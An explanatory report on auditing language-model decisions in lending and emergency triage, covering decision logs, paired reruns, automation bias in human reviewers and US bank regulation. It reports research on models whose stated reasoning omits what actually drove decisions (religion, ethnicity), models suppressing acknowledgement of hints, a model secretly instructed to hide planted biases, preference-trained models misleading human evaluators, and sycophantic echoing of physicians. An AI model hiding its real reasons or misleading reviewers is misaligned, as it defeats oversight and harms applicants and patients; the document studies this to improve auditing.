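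In the worked case, two applications from the same man differed only in a sentence about his religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, giving his debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across the 2,500 pairs used to measure the 3.7-point gap, its explanations mentioned religion in 12.4% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

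In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the letter described him as Caucasian, the same model rejected him, citing suspected fraud and an income "exceptionally high for a janitor". When the letter described him as African American, the model approved the loan, citing a "strong income level". Each explanation is reasonable by itself, and a real log would contain only one of them.

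Random variation complicates the 12.4% figure. The researchers ran each version once with some randomness switched on, so some pairs would have split even if the applications had been identical. The published gap and significance level imply that about 350 pairs split, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance produced those 130 and another 130 in the other direction, religion accounts for only about 90 splits, or 26%. Even a model that accurately cited religion in those 90 cases and no others would fall below the 30% cut-off. The model's actual rate was about half of that 26%, so its reasoning probably omitted religion in many of the cases where it mattered, but in far fewer than 88% of them.

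The ethnicity result is stronger. The same calculation gives about 120 splits in favour of minority applicants and 30 against, and the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the split decisions.

The exact cut-off has limited influence because most features were far from it. Across all the tasks, only about 8% of the citation rates for split pairs were between 20% and 40%. The researchers also secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. Their method found 34 of the 40 biases planted this way, and it correctly excluded all 40 biases that they had told the model to admit.

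The loan applications are less convincing than the method, because they include a janitor earning $156,564 and contain only letters, whereas real files also contain bank statements. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, so a lender has to decide whether a feature such as formal tone should count in its lending standard. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models in favour of women and minorities, but present this as a guess.

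QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a pretrained model, but only QwQ had extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Each had three unverbalised biases, though partly about different features. For both, about 97% of the features that significantly affected decisions were cited in the model's reasoning. The extra training therefore didn't make the reasoning a noticeably better guide to what affected decisions.

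### How far to trust stated reasoning

Researchers can measure omissions more directly by planting a hint and checking whether the model admits to using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which invite them to agree with a suggested answer, 53.9% of the time on average. This is worrying for triage because patients often suggest their own diagnosis.

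These rates depend partly on how acknowledgements are identified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement when they write the answer. The difference may also arise because the answers are shorter, but either way a log that keeps only the final explanation loses much of the evidence. Some suppliers provide only a summary of the thinking text, and the log should record when they do.

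The best evidence in favour of stated reasoning comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. Five other models then predicted each decision on a second profile that differed in one or two details, with and without seeing the explanation of the first decision. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

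gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in the predictors' accuracy divided by their original error rate, so a rise from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of profiles, the models' explanations produced gains between 11% and 37%. Explanations that another model wrote for the same decision helped less, so the models' own explanations seem to contain some information about themselves that another model couldn't supply. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

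*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that a model's explanations help people predict its behavior too, although the size of the benefit depended on which test cases the researchers chose. The explanations also made people more confident, which is useful only when their predictions are right.

These results are compatible with the loan experiment, because an explanation based on income and debt can predict most of a model's decisions without mentioning a religious sentence that changes the approval rate by 3.7 points. Mayne and colleagues measured how useful explanations are on average, and warn that this may not be enough where safety depends on the worst cases. They also examined successive training stages of Olmo 3, an open model, and found signs that explanations may become more faithful after pretraining. Neither they nor Arcuschin and colleagues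 isolated the effect of preference training.

Readers can't reliably judge an explanation's accuracy by how persuasive it sounds. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), when models gave opposite answers to the same question, their written reasoning was almost as similar as when their answers agreed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to change their own decision about it. Larger models did this better, but one style of prompt produced edits that looked more human and worked less well. A lender that asks its supplier for clearer explanations could get them without learning more about the decisions.

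Reviewers can still use the model's stated reasoning to find leads. If the model cites an applicant's postcode, somebody should test whether postcode affects its decisions, and software can flag triage explanations that contradict the advice given. But a feature that the reasoning doesn't mention may still have affected the decision.

### Models that read the log

A second model could read all 100,000 entries and pass the suspicious ones to staff. Suppose it flags 70 of the 100 errors and 2% of the correct decisions. Staff would then read about 2,070 cases, including 70 errors. A random sample of the same size would contain about two errors.

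The 30 errors it misses are the difficulty, because both models are likely to rate those decisions as reasonable. Hossain and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in models judging which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones by the formula for repeated vignettes.

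Using another company's model as the reader may not help much. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but among the leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across companies as within them. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open ones (a correlation of about 0.07). Even so, a majority vote of six leading judges and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, slightly worse than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. On a second set of questions, the mixed group did better.

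The cause of the overlap is unclear. Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models further as judges, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is some evidence that this kind of training is not the only cause, though the experiment was much smaller than a commercial developer's training.

A different type of automated judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper "decision models" at marking work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more time to reason. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training and unstated conventions that the human markers followed, but its results can't show which are responsible. If unstated conventions are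 the cause, writing them into the criteria might help.

None of these experiments used loan or triage logs, so a lender has to measure the overlap on its own cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers, and used 100 in some of their tests. For a log, the set should include errors that people found without the reading model's help, because errors the model flagged would overstate how many it catches. Staff also need to read some unflagged cases. In the example above, a sample of 3,000 unflagged cases would have only a 60% chance of including any of the 30 missed errors, so this check can find only large blind spots.

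### A reading plan

Since each way of searching a log misses a different kind of error, a lender or health service should combine several.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all cases | Common errors of any kind, and a fair estimate of their rate | Rare errors |
| Extra sample of denials and low-urgency ratings | Wrongful denials and under-triage | Bad loans, over-triage, and facts that nobody recorded |
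| Paired reruns | Features that change decisions without appearing in the reasoning | Errors that affect both copies |
| Links to outcomes | Missed emergencies and bad loans, including those caused by unasked questions | Wrongful denials, and anything that happened outside the linked records |

The extra sample is efficient because it targets the decisions where the least visible errors occur. If the lender refuses 8,000 of its 100,000 applicants and all 100 errors are wrongful denials, a random sample of 300 denials has a 98% chance of including at least one error, compared with 26% for a random sample of 300 from all applications. Reviewers should decide each case from the input before they look at the model's decision or reasoning, so that a fluent explanation doesn't sway them.

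When the lender combines its samples, it has to weight each by its group's share of all decisions. If 8% of decisions are denials, and 2% of denials and 0.1% of approvals are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.08 × 2% + 0.92 × 0.1%, or about 0.25%. Pooling 300 denials with 300 approvals without weighting would give an estimate of about 1%.

Paired reruns apply the loan test to real log entries, including the identical rerun that measures random variation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of ratings, depending on the model, and notes that audits rarely measure how often ratings change without any swap. If 12% of ratings change when the patient's gender is swapped, gender explains very little if 11% also change on an identical rerun, but most of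 the changes if only 2% do.

Reviewers also have to choose which details to vary, because a test limited to race and gender would miss all of the effects described below. The same paper describes an audit, checked against patient outcomes, that found harmful changes in priority linked to homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use and frequent visits, but not to race, language or insurance. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that some added descriptions changed severity scores whether their meaning was positive or negative.

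Some of these details can be medically relevant, so clinicians should decide beforehand which ones should not affect the rating. In one test, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) removed all demographic information, including age, and it warns in its appendix that this may itself affect accuracy. Chest pain, for example, means something different at 25 than at 75. Changing one detail at a time avoids this problem.

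Linking log entries to outcomes is most useful for choosing which entries to review. A health service could match its low-urgency ratings with hospital records and review every patient admitted within three days. Some will have become ill only after the contact, so a clinician has to judge what information was available to the tool or could have been collected at the time. Loan decisions take longer to check because arrears may appear a year later. Lenders need trial loans to learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, and health services need follow-up calls to learn what happened to patients who went elsewhere.

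When any of these methods finds an error, staff should search the log for similar cases. If a reviewer finds that the model denied a self-employed applicant without requesting a tax return, the lender can pull every other denial of a self-employed applicant. If there are 200, staff can read them all and reopen the wrong ones. If there are 5,000, a random sample of 100 will be enough to tell whether the share of wrongful denials is closer to 5% or 40%.

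## Making human review more than a signature

Decision logs reveal errors after the applicant has received the refusal letter. A human reviewer can stop some of them earlier, but only with enough time to read the file. If a lender receives 2,000 files a day and a proper review takes six minutes, it needs 200 hours of review a day, or 25 people working eight hours each on review alone.

Suppose the lender receives 2,000 files a day and employs five reviewers. Together they have 40 hours a day, enough to review 400 files properly at six minutes each. Either the other 1,600 join a growing backlog, or the model decides them alone, or the reviewers sign all 2,000 and spend 72 seconds on each. In 72 seconds, a person can read the model's recommendation and its reasons but not the bank statements behind them. Every file would still have a reviewer's name on it, just as it would if the lender employed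 the 25 reviewers needed to review every file properly. Only the times at which reviewers opened and closed each file would show how little time they had spent on it.

### Mass sign-off at Cigna

A lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna concerns much faster sign-off. Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which was not a language model, to check whether claims met certain requirements. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna let its doctors "sign off on the denials in batches" without considering individual claims. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that, according to the original complaint, Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which works out to about 100 hours in total.

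These are allegations, and Cigna disputes them. Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to the complaint that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The answer also lists several claims that the court had dismissed. Swift (2025) reported in *Cigna can't escape US allegations of illegal AI use in denying medical claims* that a judge let other key allegations proceed in March 2025. The judge didn't decide whether they are true. Cigna has called the press investigation behind the lawsuit "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

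Pressure on reviewers can also come from managers. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report that Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna, reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. Day says her bosses told her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

### When the advice is wrong

Reviewers with plenty of time can still repeat the model's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that measured this bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of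 the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only on the three of the six cases that contained them, scores on those three were about 28 points lower. No group worked without advice, so the trial shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not whether they would have done better alone.

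Experience seems to offer only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system, not a language model. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, just as people who review a good model's output every day have reason to trust it.

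Cited sources can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the questions may have been harder in the cases with apparent support.

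The form of the explanation may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without advice or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with no explanation, a ranked list of five, or step-by-step reasoning. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 80.0% of the time with the list, 30.6% with the single diagnosis and 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning. This comparison rests on few cases, because the list's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases and the step-by-step answer in four. Reasoning that omits what led the model to its answer can still help a radiologist, who can check each step against the scan.

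A doctor who agrees with an assistant's wrong answer may be deferring to it, or may have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, allowed for this by running the assistant in the background even when physicians couldn't see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 simulated consultations. Their first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong one 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% when they couldn't. The odds ratio was 2.08, with an interval from 0.89 to 5.19, so the study can't rule out that the advice had no effect. One of its authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

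Other studies found little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial of a model that reads tissue images. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that, in real consultations, doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had prepared the case. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

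### Does preference training make wrong answers more convincing?

The trials with clinicians used finished models, so they can't show whether preference training made the wrong advice persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after preference training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge each program. After preference training, the readers approved 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. When a different reward model was used, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The students' approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models' accuracy hardly improved.

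The experiment now looks much less representative of ordinary preference training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the answer was right.

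When researchers reran one of the three setups with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups, and they accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original result may therefore apply mainly when whoever scores the answers can't see the source material. A loan reviewer who receives only the model's summary is in a similar position, which is a good reason to show the bank statements on the same screen.

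### The case for review

Clinicians generally do better with a model than without one. However, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement when physicians had access to GPT-4, although the model scored much higher by itself. A follow-up, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), used the same cases but instructed GPT-4 to compare its answers with the physician's and criticise both. Those physicians did improve, as did those in the other recent studies.

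| Study | Participants and task | Gain over unaided work, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 27 US physicians, written cases | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 43 US physicians, the same cases | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 101 US radiologists across all groups, cases with scans | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
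| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 Spanish family doctors, simulated consultations | 12.3 (2.7 to 22.6) |
| Chanda and colleagues, not randomised | 46 physicians, dermatology questions | 11.8 (from 70.8% to 82.6%) |

The radiologists improved partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. On cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

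To justify human review, clinicians using the model should do better than the model alone as well as better than unaided clinicians, because the alternative may be to let the model decide alone. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians scored 82% to 85% with the model, and the model alone averaged 87%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the dermatology study, the model's accuracy on the questions rated by three physicians works out at 87.5%, above the 82.6% that physicians reached with its help on the full set. Neither study shows physicians with the model outperforming both unaided physicians and the model alone.

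The reason is easier to see with a formula. Let m be the model's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils:

final error rate = m(1 − d) + (1 − m)f

If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer corrects 60% of those errors while spoiling 1% of the correct decisions, the final error rate is just under 3%. If the reviewer spoils 4%, the final rate rises to 5.8%, and the lender would do better without the review. A more accurate model leaves more correct decisions for the reviewer to spoil.

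Reviewers have the best chance of improving on a model when they know something it doesn't. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Adding details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation, made these judges' decisions easier to predict, which suggests they used that information well. The same details made predictions less accurate for the judges who did worse than the algorithm. Many of the clinical trials removed the reviewers' advantage by giving doctors and the model the same text. In practice, reviewers can learn things that the model's input leaves out, as when a nurse hears that a caller is short of breath or a loan officer telephones an employer.

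No one seems to have published a randomised trial of loan officers working with a language model. In the pilot for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants judging peer-to-peer loans followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones, but they were worse at telling the two apart when the system also showed predicted outcomes. Bank staff may instead ignore advice altogether. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) cites a study at a large bank in which most managers kept their beliefs after seeing an algorithm's insights.

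### What a low override rate means

Institutions often cite the override rate, the share of the model's recommendations that reviewers change, as a sign of how well the model or the review is working. It can't serve as either without more information. Consider two lenders that each process 2,000 files a day and whose reviewers change only wrong recommendations:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
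| Model's error rate | 1% | 9% |
| Wrong recommendations a day | 20 | 180 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides a day | 18 | 18 |
| Errors that remain | 2 | 162 |

Both lenders report an override rate of 0.9%. A lender can find out which situation it is in by inserting files with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. If it inserts 20 a day, it has 100 results after a working week. Lender A's reviewers would catch about 90 and lender B's about 10, with 95% intervals for the catch rate of roughly 82% to 95% and 5% to 18%. Dividing the 18 daily overrides by the catch rate then estimates the model's total daily errors, which come to 20 for lender A (18/0.9) and 180 for lender B (18/0.1).

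The estimate depends on how closely the inserted errors resemble real ones. If lender A's reviewers catch 90% of the inserted errors but only 45% of the real ones, the model is making 40 errors a day, not 20, and 22 of them get through. The lender should therefore include some real mistakes that reviewers originally missed. It should also insert files with correct recommendations, because someone who rejects everything would catch every inserted error.

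Inserted cases must never reach a real applicant or patient, so the software has to remove them before it sends letters or books appointments. In triage they also take up a nurse's time while patients wait. A service could insert them only in quiet hours, but it would then learn little about how well busy nurses catch errors.

### Comparing review designs

The costs below assume 2,000 files a day and six minutes for each review.

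| Design | Reviewing hours a day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide before seeing the advice | 200, plus time to compare answers | Correct judgements that reviewers abandon after seeing the advice |
| A second reader for one file in ten | 20 extra | Errors in the other files, and errors both readers make |
| Twenty inserted errors | 2 extra, plus preparation | Kinds of error that nobody thinks to insert |
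| Review of the least certain fifth only | 40 | Errors the model makes confidently |
| Appeals | About 3, for six half-hour appeals | Errors that nobody contests |

The evidence is weak that reviewers are more accurate when they decide before seeing the model's opinion. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 3.0 points higher than those who decided first (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone (1.1 to 16). In the dermatology study, physicians committed to an answer before they saw the model's, yet they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted.

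The order can affect the model as well. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model was instructed to analyse the case independently, but it repeated all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases where it received them, compared with 3% where it didn't. The researchers suspect sycophancy from preference training, but they tested only the finished model. A service can avoid the problem by running the model before it receives the reviewer's answer. The main benefit of having the reviewer decide first is probably the record it leaves, which lets the service count how often the model's advice corrects reviewers and how often it misleads them.

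If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they catch only 72%. Showing both the same persuasive advice from the model is likely to raise that correlation, so the second reviewer should see neither the advice nor the first reviewer's decision. There seems to be no trial of this design with language-model advice, and its benefit in lending and triage is unproven.

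Researchers already use planted errors to measure automation bias, which is good evidence that the method can detect it. Those experiments didn't address whether reviewers in a live service become more attentive when they know that some files are tests. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations given to one group were wrong, far more than a reviewer would normally see, so a lender can't use its results to estimate how many errors its own staff miss.

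**Reviewing only uncertain cases** is the one design in the table that lets five reviewers spend six minutes on every selected file. It depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong, but ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. If the least certain fifth of cases contains half of the errors, reviewers never see the other half.

A signal from outside the model may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had been trained to use AI. The physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language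 models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. Using planted errors may also have made the light seem more effective than it would be in practice, because there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same errors. The leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested made many of the same mistakes, and the light could show green for mistakes like these.

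Human review of uncertain loan decisions can also introduce discrimination. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a case where a model tentatively recommends approval and the loan officer refuses the loan. If officers do this more often to applicants from a protected group, the group's members end up worse off than they would have been with the model alone. The example is hypothetical, but *Man and machine* cites a study of sentencing in which race was one of the factors that predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. A lender should therefore count overrides by group and direction, and run its paired tests on both the model's recommendations and the decisions made after review.

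**Appeals.** Applicants and patients know facts that the file may lack, and they have a strong reason to point out mistakes. In its report on the allegations against Cigna, Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) says that around 80% of the denials customers appealed were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong. Suppose a lender denies 8,000 applicants a year, 80 appeal and 64 win. The appeals alone can't show whether the lender made 64 wrongful denials or several thousand. To find out, it has to review a random sample of the uncontested denials.

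Appeals work less well in triage than in lending. If a tool wrongly sends a patient home, the patient may not know anything is wrong until the illness gets worse, which would be too late for a formal complaint. The nearest equivalent to an appeal is an easy way to reach a nurse immediately, with a record of every patient who uses it and what the nurse decides. Neither this nor a credit appeal finds many errors in the person's favour, since few borrowers complain about a loan they shouldn't have received.

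With only five reviewers, the lender could spend 30 of its 40 daily review hours on the 300 least certain files, five on 50 files drawn at random from the rest, two on inserted errors and three on appeals. It would have to tell applicants and examiners that the model decides most cases without human review. If the random files or the inserted errors show that too many mistakes get through, the lender has to hire more reviewers or give the model fewer decisions.

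## What bank and health regulators already ask for

A lender that lets a model decide most applications without review may have to defend that choice to an examiner or a court. Lending law mostly regulates the decision, regardless of the technology behind it. A US lender, for example, must give a refused applicant accurate reasons whether the refusal came from a loan officer, a credit score or a language model. How medical-device law treats software depends first on what its maker intends it to do and whether it advises a clinician or a patient. Much of what regulators have written specifically about AI is guidance, which they can't enforce by itself.

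### What changed for US banks in 2026

Under guidance dating from 2011, US bank examiners expected banks to validate their models, monitor the results and have people independent of the developers challenge the models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew that guidance on 17 April 2026, along with its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. It issued a replacement the same day with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

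The replacement guidance still covers testing, validation and monitoring. But as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains, it leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

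A bank might use a language model to read borrowers' accounts and a decision-tree model to turn the figures into a default risk. The guidance would cover only the decision-tree model, even though a misread income figure would distort its estimate. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that each model had a named owner and an independent validator under the old guidance, while the new guidance does not settle who is responsible for mistakes that AI agents pass to one another. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of these systems.

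The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November by issuing a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) and a framework for its examiners. The federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI after an executive order, so the term includes even a modest drafting assistant. In the framework, the OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses it covers and suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

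The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The right-hand column below illustrates what a lender might show an examiner and is not OCC text.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Possible evidence for a loan-screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | A written limit: it may summarise accounts but not propose a risk rating |
| Risk | What follows if its output is unfit for use | An estimate of yearly wrongful denials and bad loans |
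| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Software that stops the model from sending a refusal by itself |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | A named owner, and reviewers' catch rate on inserted errors |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | A tested way to return to the previous credit score |
| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Repeated paired tests, decision logs and an independent audit |

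The purpose pillar addresses the drift described earlier, in which a tool bought to enter borrowers' figures ends up influencing risk ratings. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that a bank may state the limits on a system in testable terms. The OCC also suggests that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. An examiner could therefore object to the drift without finding any bad loans.

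### Risk levels and substantive review

The OCC's framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into four risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the method's seven factors: the consequence of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, whether the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from.

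The OCC gives real-time credit decisions as an example of Tier 1, the critical level, and places AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). At the other end, Tier 4 covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The OCC requires no scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to any tier.

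The difference between Tier 1 and Tier 2 depends heavily on the human reviewer. In the earlier example, five reviewers together signed 2,000 files a day, spending 72 seconds on each file. The lender could call this assisted underwriting, but an examiner who looked at the times might reasonably conclude that the model was making the decisions.

The OCC's description of substantive review supports that reading, since a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, modify or halt an action. Greenberg Traurig notes that high-volume approvals may undermine the oversight, and the National Law Review says that an approval that amounts to clicking a button won't necessarily count as meaningful. The five reviewers might have the authority and expertise, but they lack the capacity. The same test applies to a person who monitors an autonomous system instead of approving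 each decision, who needs enough time to stop a wrong refusal before it reaches the applicant.

Banks still have to choose how to measure whether review works. A good measure would be the share of deliberately inserted errors that review catches. Average accuracy would not be enough. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that monitoring may also need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm.

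The OCC suggests that after a failure, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the repairs are complete. To identify everyone affected, a lender would need to search its logs for similar cases, as described earlier, including those of people who never appealed.

Banks that buy their models also need information from suppliers. The framework encourages them to consider whether their contracts require advance notice of material changes, let them test the system and make clear who is responsible for errors. Greenberg Traurig adds that the bank remains accountable even when its software vendor relies on another company's model and the bank has no contract with that company.

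### How much force the framework has

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Most of the framework describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Law firms still advise banks to prepare for questions based on it. They have an interest in selling that preparation, but the advice is sensible because the framework gives examiners a list of places to look, and they can still act under existing laws on fair lending, disclosure and safe banking practice.

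It also covers only national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks, so many online lenders fall outside it. State bank supervisors published their own AI framework in September 2026, according to Steptoe. Mondaq's *OCC Announces Guidance Reducing Compliance Scope For Community Banks* reports that in January 2026 the OCC stopped requiring examiners to assess small national banks' fair-lending risk on a fixed schedule. Examiners may therefore take longer to notice when a small bank's model treats applicants unequally, although the law the bank is breaking hasn't changed.

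### Giving reasons for a denial

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, sex, religion, age and receipt of public assistance. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses a consumer must either give specific reasons or explain the applicant's right to request them. Reasons such as "you did not meet our internal standards" or "your score was too low" are too vague. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered.

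A conventional score makes this fairly easy. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a method that compares an applicant with people who only just passed:

shortfall on a factor = average points of those who just passed − applicant's points

Suppose applicants who just passed averaged 48 points for their debts, 41 for length of credit history and 33 for income. A refused applicant scored 20, 30 and 35. The shortfalls are 28, 11 and −2, so the lender cites debts first and credit history second. Income didn't count against the applicant. The method works because the score is a sum of points, and the lender can see what each factor contributed.

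A language model has no such points. It may write that the applicant's debts were too high, but the experiments on stated reasoning showed that something else may have caused the decision. Copying the model's explanation into the notice could therefore give the applicant a false reason. The applicant might spend a year paying off debts and be no more likely to get the loan.

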